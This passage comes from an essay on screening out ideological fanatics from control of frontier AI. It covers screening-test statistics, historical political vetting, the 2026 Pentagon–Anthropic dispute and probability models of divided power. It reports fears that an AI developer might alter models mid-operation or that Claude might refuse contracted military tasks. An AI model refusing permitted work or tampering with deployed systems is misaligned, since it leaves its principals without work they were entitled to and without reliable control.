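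The test flags 16 fanatics and 98 other people, so a committee that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about six innocent people for every fanatic. The test would still help, because only four fanatics remain among the 886 people who pass. If the committee picks a chief executive at random from those 886, the chance of getting a fanatic drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 220.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show.

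| Assumptions for 1,000 candidates | People flagged | Fanatics among them | Share of fanatics among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% are fanatics, test catches 80% | 114 | 16 | 0.45% |
| The same, but gaming cuts detection to 20% | 102 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 8% are fanatics, test catches 80% | 156 | 64 | 1.9% |
| 2% are fanatics, and those flagged take a second, equally good test | 23 after both tests | 13 | 0.74% |

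Gaming the test removes most of its benefit. If the test catches only 20 percent of the fanatics, the committee still turns away 98 innocent people, but 1.8 percent of those who pass are fanatics, hardly better than with no test. The committee might also become less watchful because everyone it hires has passed the test.

A second test would greatly reduce the number of innocent candidates flagged, to the 10 or so who fail both, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two questionnaires would probably flag many of the same blunt or very religious people. The mistakes might overlap less if the committee followed a questionnaire with an investigation of the person's record. The committee would also miss about three of the fanatics the first test had caught.

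Existing measures are not nearly accurate enough for the first row of the table. If fanatics' and non-fanatics' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the two averages must be about 2.1 standard deviations apart for a test to catch 80 percent of fanatics while flagging 10 percent of non-fanatics. The averages for the Jehovah's Witnesses and the other Christians differed by about one standard deviation. With that gap, a test that flagged 10 percent of non-fanatics would catch about 39 percent of fanatics, even if everyone answered honestly.

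A test this weak could still be useful if a flag led only to a closer look. Investigating about 100 people out of 1,000 is reasonable for posts this powerful, and an innocent person would lose some time and privacy rather than a career. Using the test to bar people automatically would be indefensible.

### Fanatics who hid nothing

Better measurement would not have helped much against Hitler or Lenin, who published their views years before they took power. Lenin wrote in 1913 that Marxist doctrine "is omnipotent because it is true".

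In April 1933 Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, sent London a long dispatch that summarized *Mein Kampf* and warned that Hitler still meant what he had written. The assessment was accurate and ministers read it, but Hitler was already in office, and Britain spent much of the next six years trying to come to terms with him. In Germany, over a third of the voters had supported his party in July 1932, and the conservatives who helped him into power thought they could control him. A test score would not have given them the will to stop him.

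These examples don't show that detection is useless. Famous fanatics are a biased sample, because a mass movement needs a leader who advertises the cause. Pol Pot, by contrast, kept even his identity secret from most Cambodians for more than a year after taking power. Someone who wants to control frontier AI doesn't need a mass movement, so they have less reason to publish anything. An AI company's board also differs from an electorate, because a handful of directors who learned something alarming about a candidate could choose someone else, unless the candidate had already won them over.

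A good test would be most useful when a candidate is quiet about their views and a small, independent group can still reject them. It would add little when the fanatic is outspoken and popular, or already controls the votes.

### A study that would settle the question

To know whether a test predicts dangerous conduct, researchers would have to give it to people before they gain power and then track what they do. They could recruit 5,000 young politicians, military officers and company founders from several countries, and collect questionnaires, interviews with colleagues and past writings. They would then seal the scores so that nobody's career depended on them. Over the next 20 years, judges who had not seen the scores would record who threatened opponents, broke the law to keep power or supported violence. If 2 percent turned out to be fanatics, the study would include about 100 of them,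 enough to estimate an 80 percent detection rate to within about eight percentage points.

Such a study would be slow, and the researchers would have to decide what to do about a frightening score. It would also miss the effect of high stakes, because participants who knew their results were secret would have less reason to lie.

A historical study would be faster. Researchers could gather the early writings of several hundred political leaders, including many who sounded violent but never hurt anyone. They would remove names, dates and other identifying details, and have people and language models rate each text for the triad. Comparing the ratings with what the leaders later did would show how many false alarms the method produces, which the famous cases can't show. The researchers would need to include obscure leaders, or use models trained only on older texts, to keep the models from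 recognizing the writers.

The cheapest study would test whether fanatics can game the screening, and it could start now. Researchers could recruit people whose records leave no doubt that they have belonged to violent movements and still hold the beliefs, mix them with ordinary volunteers, and pay a large bonus to everyone who passes. If four out of five of the extremists passed, there would be little point in waiting 20 years for the other studies' results.

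## Whether screening gets turned on political opponents

Even a test that identified fanatics perfectly would be dangerous if the people running it wanted to get rid of their opponents. Governments have screened people for dangerous beliefs many times. Some of this screening was abused in the way critics fear, but some vetting systems have run for decades with little political trouble.

### The American loyalty program

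President Truman created the federal loyalty program in March 1947. Its stated aims were to keep disloyal people out of government and to protect loyal employees from unfounded accusations. Soviet intelligence had recruited many American officials in the 1930s and 1940s, so the danger was real. But Truman was also under pressure from Republicans, who had just won control of Congress and accused his party of being soft on communism. His adviser Clark Clifford said years later that the White House hadn't believed there was a serious problem.

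The program covered civilian employees of every rank, including postal clerks. The FBI checked names against its files and investigated further if it found something. A board inside the employee's department then decided whether there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the person disloyal. The evidence could include "sympathetic association" with any group on a list that the attorney general drew up. An employee could appeal to a Loyalty Review Board, which was also part of the government. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard to a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty.

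Dorothy Bailey, who trained staff at the federal employment service, lost her job because unnamed informants had told the FBI she was a communist. She denied it under oath. The chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, Seth Richardson, admitted at her hearing that he did not know who the informants were. She was asked whether she had written to the Red Cross about its practice of separating blood by the donor's race. Communists opposed segregation, so opposing it had become a sign of communism. The Supreme Court split four to four on her case in 1951, which let the dismissal stand.

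By 1953 the program had checked almost five million people, and the FBI had carried out about 26,000 full investigations. The boards dismissed or rejected about 560 people, and more than 6,000 others resigned or withdrew their applications before a decision, some of them perhaps for unrelated reasons. Richardson told the Senate in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered any espionage. The FBI caught a Soviet spy in the Justice Department, Judith Coplon, in 1949, but only because codebreakers had read Soviet cables.

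The program also punished people for giving unwelcome advice. John Service, an American diplomat in wartime China, had reported that the Communists were strong and the Nationalist government was corrupt. After the Communists won, Senator Joseph McCarthy accused him of disloyalty. The State Department's own board cleared Service repeatedly, but the Loyalty Review Board overruled it in December 1951, and the department dismissed him the same day. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that the department had broken its own rules in dismissing him.

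Truman's party started the screening partly to protect itself from its opponents, who then used the screening to attack his officials. In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced the program with a broader one that screened for security risks of any kind, including "sexual perversion", and agencies dismissed large numbers of gay employees. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited dismissals under the program to sensitive posts.

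### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research. In 1949 he and the commission's other scientific advisers opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month.

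The law required the commission to consider a person's character, associations and loyalty. Nearly all of the 24 charges against Oppenheimer concerned communist friends, relatives and donations, and the commission had known about most of these when it cleared him in 1947. One charge was about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission picked the three members of the hearing board. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had clashed with Oppenheimer, and he received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defense was not allowed to see.

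In May 1954 the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, although all three members considered him loyal. The commissioners agreed by four to one in June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Oppenheimer had admitted that he lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviets, and a fair conduct test would have counted that against him. But nobody has produced convincing evidence that he gave away secrets. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had violated its own rules.

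The Oppenheimer hearing is the most worrying precedent for AI. It covered one sensitive post and had written charges, defense lawyers, weeks of testimony and a further review, so it would have looked respectable on paper. But it had no one independent of the officials Oppenheimer had annoyed. The head of an AI company who argues with the government about weapons would be in a similar position.

### West Germany's decree against radicals

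In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the premiers of the West German states agreed to keep enemies of the constitution out of public service. Some of the student radicals of 1968 had talked of a "long march through the institutions", and left-wing terrorists had begun to attack the state. Every applicant had to guarantee that they would always support the free democratic order. Membership in an organization hostile to the constitution usually created enough doubt to justify rejection.

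Each hiring authority made its own decisions after asking the domestic intelligence service what it knew. Public service in West Germany included teachers, mail carriers and train drivers, so the service checked about 3.5 million people. The authorities rejected about 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 260 employees. The decree applied to both political extremes but mostly affected the left, especially members of the German Communist Party, which was legal. The typical evidence was party membership, a candidacy in a local election or participation in a student protest, rather than a crime.

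Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony. She had joined the Communist Party in 1972, and the state made her a permanent civil servant in 1979. It suspended her in 1986 and then dismissed her for her party work, although nobody accused her of indoctrinating pupils and the school was satisfied with her teaching. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and association. The judges noted that her job posed no security risk and that dismissal would make it nearly impossible for her to work as a teacher.

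The Vogt ruling would give limited protection to someone an AI screener rejected. In two German cases in 1986, the court found no violation because it saw them as disputes about access to the civil service, whereas Vogt already had a permanent post. Her job, teaching French, also involved far less risk than running a frontier AI company.

The federal government stopped checking every applicant in 1979, and the last state, Bavaria, stopped in 1991. Brandt later called the decree a mistake. It nearly kept Winfried Kretschmann, who had belonged to a Maoist group as a student, from getting a teaching post. He became premier of Baden-Württemberg in 2011 as a moderate Green, and in 2023 he publicly expressed regret to the people the state had treated unjustly.

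West Germany had a free press and strong courts, and the people who wrote the decree were democrats. These safeguards probably helped keep exclusions low, at roughly one for every 2,300 people checked. But the state still screened people for almost two decades, and those it identified were mostly schoolteachers.

### Iran's Guardian Council

Iran's Guardian Council decides who may run for president and parliament. The supreme leader fills six of its twelve seats with experts in Islamic law, and parliament elects the other six members from lawyers nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the supreme leader also appoints. The stated purpose of the screening is to make sure candidates are qualified. A president must be trustworthy and pious and believe in the principles of the Islamic Republic, and the council interprets these requirements as it likes.

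Iran's Guardian Council approved 7 of the 592 people who registered for the 2021 presidential election and 6 of 80 in 2024. In 2013 it barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, who had served two terms as president. In 2021 it barred Ali Larijani, who had been speaker of parliament for twelve years, and he publicly demanded to know why. It has never approved a woman for president. Rejected candidates cannot appeal to an independent court, but in 2005 the council reinstated two reformists after the supreme leader asked it to.

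Iran's Guardian Council still vetted candidates for the 2024 presidential election, but it approved Masoud Pezeshkian, a moderate it had rejected in 2021, and he won. It may have approved him because fewer than half of voters had turned out in 2021.

Iran's Guardian Council was designed to protect clerical rule, so nobody needed to capture it. Its vetting does the reverse of screening for fanaticism, since a candidate certain of the founding doctrine would have an advantage over one who had to hide doubts about it. The danger for a democracy is that it might set up a screening body with good intentions and then elect someone who changes its criteria.

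### Critics and job applicants in the United States

American presidents have recently used clearances against people who criticized them. President Biden set a small precedent in February 2021, when he said that Donald Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings former presidents usually get, because of his "erratic behavior". Trump went much further on his first day back in office, in January 2025, when he revoked the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that a story damaging to Biden's son had the marks of a Russian operation. His order accused them of using their former positions to influence an election. He also revoked the clearance of John Bolton, a former adviser who had written a book critical of Trump.

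In March 2025 a further memorandum withdrew access to classified information from people including Kamala Harris; Liz Cheney; Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud; and Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers. The only stated reason was that their access was no longer in the national interest. Many had left government and lost little in practice, but Zaid needed his clearance to represent clients.

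Courts usually stay out of clearance decisions, following a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that such judgments belong to the executive. But in December 2025 a federal judge issued a preliminary order restoring Zaid's access, after finding that the government had withdrawn it without an individual review and in retaliation for his work. In May and June 2025, four other judges struck down presidential orders against law firms that had opposed Trump or employed his critics. Under those orders, agencies also had to suspend the firms' clearances.

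In May 2025 the federal government's personnel office introduced four short essays for applicants to most federal jobs. One asked applicants to choose one or two of the president's executive orders or policy initiatives and explain how they would help carry them out. The office presented the essays as a way to find skilled and committed people. After critics called this a loyalty test, the office told agencies that applicants could skip the essays and that the essays must not be used as an ideological test. Three unions sued that November, arguing that the question still pressured people to praise the president. The question is milder than anything in the 1947 program, but it was meant for far more jobs than the ones where a president can fairly expect political support.

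### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent test of whether the American government would use a security power against an AI developer came in 2026. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

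On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. As of September, no other American company had received this designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

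The government set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. It also objected that the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had allegedly asked for a role in approving operations, and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". In public, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of putting "Silicon Valley ideology above American lives".

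Anthropic wanted the limits because it thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The first ruling was the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than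 any other company's "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic.

Other facts in the order also suggest that fear of sabotage was probably not the main motive. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the two restrictions already in place. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

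A month after Lin's ruling, a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite conclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed, as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation and stressed that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court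 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's fear has some basis, since Anthropic openly trains its general models to refuse some requests, even from Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain why an aircraft engine maker, for example, should have to stop using Claude in its own offices.

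The government eventually gave up that position. Its lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm note *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

For now both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work, while Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the rule against contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government has appealed Lin's earlier, preliminary order, and the appeal was still open in October. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic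 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Congress may settle the matter for future cases. The forum post *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense bill under discussion in July would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk because it refused contract terms.

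Congress wrote the law Lin considered to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, but officials applied it to an American company during a public quarrel about policy. Nobody in this dispute was screening for fanaticism, and the target was a company rather than a person. Still, a law against fanatics controlling AI would use vaguer words than "sabotage", so it would be easier to apply beyond its purpose.

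### Vetting that did not become a purge

Vetting isn't always turned on political opponents. British regulators have approved or rejected senior bankers for decades, under governments of both main parties, and no government appears to have used the process to remove its opponents. American reliability programs for nuclear workers have also run for a long time without a known political purge. Both kinds of vetting deal mostly with honesty, competence and fitness for the job.

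Bankers and reactor operators seldom threaten a government, though, so politicians have had little reason to interfere with their screening. Czech vetting is a better comparison because the posts were political. In 1991 Czechoslovakia barred former secret police officers, informers and senior Communist officials from many high public positions, initially for five years. The Czech Republic later extended the law indefinitely. The interior ministry checked people against the old files, and those it barred could go to court. Only about 3 percent of several hundred thousand checks found a disqualifying past.

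The Czech system had faults. The secret police files were incomplete and sometimes wrong, and the law treated frightened informers much like eager ones. In 2014 parliament also exempted government ministers. The finance minister at the time was Andrej Babiš, a billionaire whom the files listed as an agent, though he denies having been one. The people in power had excused themselves from the test rather than turning it on their rivals. A similar exemption in AI screening could be just as harmful as targeting rivals, because engineers would be screened while their bosses were not.

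The history of American security clearances allows a comparison of screening before and after employees gained stronger rights to challenge decisions. In the 1950s an aircraft executive named William Greene lost his job because the Navy withdrew his clearance, partly over his former wife's political friends, and he never learned who had informed on him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor in 1959. The next year Eisenhower gave contractors' employees the right to written reasons, a hearing and usually the chance to question witnesses. Purges of suspected leftists did not return, though the Cold War lasted another three decades. But fair hearings couldn't protect people whom the criteria themselves treated as a risk. Officials went on denying clearances to gay people, often on the theory that spies could blackmail them, until President Clinton ended the practice in 1995.

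Those hearings also protect people only if the government holds them. In 2025 Trump bypassed the usual process and withdrew his critics' clearances by direct order.

### Which features made the difference

The table compares these cases on the features most likely to matter.

| Case | What it judged | Who decided | Independent appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US loyalty program, 1947–53 | Beliefs and associations | Boards inside the government | Courts, with little success at first | About 560 people excluded, no spies found |
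| Oppenheimer, 1954 | Associations, character and policy advice | The agency he had advised | None that he used | Excluded, annulled in 2022 |
| West Germany, from 1972 | Mostly party membership | Hiring authorities | Courts, after long delays | About 1,250 rejected and 260 dismissed |
| Iran's Guardian Council | Loyalty to clerical rule | A body the supreme leader dominates | None | Almost all presidential hopefuls excluded |
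| British senior bankers | Honesty, competence and solvency | Financial regulators | A tribunal | No known purge |
| Czech officials, from 1991 | Past role in the Communist regime | The interior ministry, from files | Courts | About 3 percent of checks disqualifying |

The systems that stayed out of politics relied mainly on what people had done, used published criteria, and allowed appeals to someone outside the government. They also covered limited sets of posts. The loyalty program and the German decree covered millions of ordinary jobs, so officials could suspect many people even though there was little danger to find.

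None of these features is enough by itself. Oppenheimer's post was very narrow, the Guardian Council's criteria are in the constitution, and Vogt had access to good courts, but Strasbourg did not rule until nine years after her suspension. The independence of the people deciding seems to matter most, because a biased board can get around nearly every other rule.

Six cases are far too few to prove this. Most of the abusive cases are famous because they went wrong, while vetting that goes smoothly rarely gets written about. The cases also differ in many other ways. For example, a country with strong courts is more likely to set up a fair appeal, but it is also more likely to avoid purges for other reasons. Designers can use the comparison to see which mistakes to avoid, but not to estimate how safe a well-designed body would be.

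Bank screening gives the least guidance about what happens when the stakes are very high. If frontier AI brings the power that supporters of screening fear, a government will care much more about who runs an AI company than about who runs a bank. A screening body for AI would face the political pressure that Strauss's commission faced, and a large company might also try to use the body against competitors.

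### Safeguards for an AI screening body

A screening law designed with this record in mind would start by naming the few posts it covers, such as chief executives, controlling owners and the few employees who can move model weights. It should also cover the officials who direct government AI, so that the people in power can't exempt themselves. It would exclude people only for conduct, such as violence, threats or lying to a regulator. It would also state that no one can be excluded for belonging to a legal party, criticizing the government or refusing a contract.

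Several institutions would appoint the members for long, overlapping terms, and exclusion would need a large majority. Suppose the governing party, the opposition and the courts each choose three members of a panel of nine, and exclusion takes seven votes. The governing party could then exclude someone only with support from both other groups. But any three members could protect a fanatic from their own side. The US Federal Election Commission has a similar rule and has often deadlocked. No party may hold more than three of its six seats, and most decisions need four votes.

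Appeals should go to a court that can see all the evidence, can reinstate people, and must rule within weeks. In an emergency, the body could immediately suspend a person's access to the models, but the suspension would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. The body would publish its reasons, with secrets removed. The law would expire after perhaps five years unless the legislature renewed it.

A determined leader could defeat many of these protections. Legal terms of office protect members only if someone enforces them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for misconduct or neglect. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to undermine public institutions, and a body that could disqualify such leaders would be an obvious target. The safeguards are therefore weakest once a dangerous person leads the government,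 and that person would find a body with the power to exclude people useful.

### What evidence would settle it

Researchers could learn more from history by listing every vetting system that a set of 50 countries has used since 1945, instead of relying on famous cases. They would record each system's rules before looking at its results, then compare how often it excluded the government's supporters and opponents who had similar records. Changes of government would be especially informative. If exclusions suddenly shifted from one party to the other after an election, while the rules and people's conduct stayed the same, that would be good evidence of political capture.

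The same method would work poorly on an AI body because it would exclude so few people. Suppose half of those it screens support the governing party. If it excluded 20 people, a split of 15 to 5 would be suspicious, because one at least that lopsided happens by chance only about 4 percent of the time. If it excluded five people, even a result where all five came from one side would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. Limiting the number of posts reduces the harm a captured body can do, but also makes the capture harder to prove.

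Researchers could test for political bias by giving hundreds of trained adjudicators invented case files that differ only in the person's politics, such as a threat made by a socialist in one version and by a nationalist in the other. A large gap between the decisions on the two versions would show that the adjudicators were biased. The experiment would not show how they would act under political pressure, such as a phone call from a president's office about a particular case.

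The most convincing evidence that a screening body could resist political pressure would come from real decisions that went against the interests of people in power. If the body cleared a prominent critic whom the president wanted removed, or excluded one of the president's allies, and its members kept their jobs and budget afterward, it would have shown some independence. It would need to do this under more than one government. It could start building this record as an advisory body, when a politically driven decision would do limited harm.

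## Whether screening or dividing power lowers the risk more

A screening body would need years to prove that it can resist political pressure, and dividing power slows decisions. Deciding whether to accept either drawback is easier with a rough estimate of how much each measure lowers the risk. Simple arithmetic gives a fairly clear answer, but it relies on assumptions that have often proved false in the past.

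### A simple model

Let p be the chance that any one controller is a fanatic, and n the number of controllers. Suppose for now that one controller being a fanatic makes it no more or less likely that another is. The chance that none of them is a fanatic is then (1 − p)^n. If any controller can do the harm alone, the risk is the chance that at least one is a fanatic, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The risk falls if controllers have to agree. Two people who must both consent are dangerous only if both are fanatics. If each independently has a chance p of being a fanatic, the chance that both are is p². A panel of nine that decides by majority is dangerous only if at least five members are fanatics.

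The table uses the invented base rate of 2 percent from the hiring example and the 0.45 percent that remained after a fairly accurate test.

| Who can do the harm | Risk if 2% are fanatics | Risk if 0.45% are fanatics |
|---|---|---|
| One person in sole charge | 2% | 0.45% |
| Any one of ten people | 18% | 4.4% |
| Any one of 100 people | 87% | 36% |
| Two people who must both agree | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 49,000 |
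| A majority of nine people | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 4.4 billion |

Spreading power therefore lowers the risk only if people must agree before using it. Ten people who can each act alone are about nine times as dangerous as one, and even after screening they are twice as dangerous as one unscreened person. But two unscreened people who must agree are about one-eleventh as dangerous as one screened person. Requiring a second person's agreement lowers the risk more than a good screening test does, and it doesn't involve judging anyone's beliefs.

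Screening still greatly reduces a panel's risk in proportional terms. If 8 percent of candidates were fanatics instead of 2 percent, the chance that fanatics would hold a majority on a panel of nine would be about 1 in 3,200, more than 800 times higher.

The model treats all fanatics as natural allies, so it probably overstates the danger of panels. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that communists, religious fundamentalists and ethnic nationalists usually see one another as mortal enemies. They can still cooperate for a while, as Stalin and Hitler did for almost two years.

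The model also leaves out the harm a fanatic can do by blocking a decision. If all nine members had to consent, there would be a 17 percent chance that at least one fanatic held a veto. That fanatic could block an urgent repair to a dangerous AI model if the repair needed the panel's approval. A majority rule mostly avoids this problem.

### When one faction fills every seat

Independence is the least realistic assumption. If one movement always chooses every member, a panel of nine is no safer than a single person. Even a 1 percent chance that a single fanatical movement appoints all nine would put the panel's risk at 1 percent or more, over 25,000 times the figure in the table.

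The Soviet Union shows how this can happen. In mid-1924 seven men shared power as full members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. One of them, Stalin, ran the office that assigned party officials to their posts, and used it to fill the party with people who owed him their careers. By the end of 1930 he was the only one of the seven still on the committee.

People who are not fanatics may also vote with fanatics, out of fear or because they hope to gain something. When the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws in March 1933, the Nazis held 288 of its 647 seats, but 444 members voted in favor.

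In engineering, a common-mode failure is a fault that disables several safeguards at once. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to nuclear guards in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He warned that adding guards can make a site less secure, because each new guard might be a traitor and because people take less care when they expect others to do the checking. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found that common-mode errors could make the larger force less secure, and that reduced effort made this worse.

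An AI company could have the same trouble with approvals. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, cites a spacecraft flaw that more than 100 reviewers missed. If engineers sign whatever a colleague has already signed, requiring two signatures is no safer than requiring one.

Adding people can sometimes lower the risk. Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that a larger force is more likely to include an insider, but adds that the other guards may find that insider easier to deal with. In the model too, an extra person raises the risk if they can act alone and lowers it if they can stop someone else.

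The number of controllers can also affect p. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that when more people need security clearances, agencies often vet them less reliably. In 2014, 5.1 million Americans had clearances. A company that gives 500 engineers access to its model weights will probably investigate each of them less thoroughly than if it had given access to only 20.

### Harm that one person can do alone

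No approval rule helps if a technology lets anyone do enormous harm without permission. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if people had been able to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be sure it is false.

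Bostrom's argument follows the same logic as the table rows where anyone can act alone. In a large enough population, somebody will want to destroy a city. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly. Besides ideological hatred, he lists revenge, extortion, mental illness and curiosity as motives for mass destruction, so even a perfect test for fanaticism would miss many of these people.

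Bostrom estimates that halving the number of potential attackers would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might take one attacker to devastate civilization, or a thousand. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten across the range of uncertainty. Halving the number of attackers then saves civilization only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk falls by about 10 percent if the range spans three powers of ten, and by about 5 percent if it spans six.

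He makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Closer screening of those specialists could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk and buy time for other defenses. This is probably the best argument for screening at AI companies, where few people can access the weights of the newest models. The opportunity ends when someone publishes or steals the weights. With 1,000 independent holders who could each do the harm, the modeled risk is 99 percent even after screening.

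The economist Robin Hanson doubts the premise that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, he says he has yet to see data showing this. The record of terrorism gives him some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill on a vast scale, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The September 11, 2001 attack is still the deadliest terrorist attack. But past data are weak evidence about a technology that would give a small group the skills Aum lacked.

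### Whether many holders restrain one another

The risk would also be lower than the model's estimate if the other holders could defend themselves or retaliate. Nuclear weapons are the longest-running example. Nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Stalin had the bomb for his last few years and Mao for more than a decade, and North Korea's rulers have had it since 2006. Althaus and co-authors count all three regimes as fanatical. If fanaticism alone made rulers use any weapon they had, there would probably have been another nuclear attack by now.

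Bostrom attributes some of this stability to technology. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back even after a surprise attack, partly because its submarines were so hard to find. If both sides' weapons had been easy to destroy, each would have had a strong reason to fire first, and peaceful intentions might not have prevented war. The safety of dividing control of AI therefore depends on whether each developer could survive a rival's first move. If the first to pull ahead could disable all the others, having five developers might only make each of them hurry.

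The threat of retaliation also did not protect the people these rulers already controlled. China had nuclear weapons throughout the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's campaign against supposed class enemies killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and no foreign army intervened.

In the final of a US government computer security contest in August 2025, AI systems built by seven teams found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The organizers arranged for the teams to publish their tools so that many defenders could use them. This newer evidence supports the view that broad access can strengthen defense, at least where a defender can fix a weakness before an attacker exploits it. It has little bearing on biology, where a society can't get a fix to everyone overnight.

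### A divided world with fanatics in it

Dividing the world into separate domains is different from dividing a decision. Suppose 100 rulers each control 1 percent of the world's resources, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being a fanatic. Fanatics will then control 2 percent of the world's resources on average, the same as if one such ruler controlled everything. But the division replaces a 2 percent chance of total disaster with an 87 percent chance that some people live under a fanatic.

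Most people would accept that trade, since other domains would survive and some victims could flee. But Althaus and co-authors warn that the outcome may still be bad, because fanatics could permanently control a small part of the universe, and even 1 percent of it could contain suffering on an astronomical scale. Advanced AI might let such a regime crush any revolt, and its leaders might live indefinitely. If technology favors defense, it will protect the fanatics too, and neighbors may decide that intervening would require too much sacrifice or violate the regime's sovereignty. Both concerns already discourage intervention in North Korea.

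This possibility is speculative but not far-fetched. The essay cites users of Metaculus, a prediction website, who gave a 74 percent chance that several powers, rather than one, would hold transformative AI.

The argument that many holders make the world safer depends partly on whose safety we mean. Defensive technology protects a peaceful state from a fanatical neighbor, but it also makes the neighbor's subjects harder to rescue. Althaus and co-authors think pooled decisions are safer than broad sovereignty, though still vulnerable. They suggest that the most important rule in any future constitution would be a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering. Rulers could still govern their domains in most ways, but the ban would rule out the worst thing a fanatic could do. Enforcing it would require some power above the domains, and that power would need to be divided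 too.

### Who seeks powerful posts

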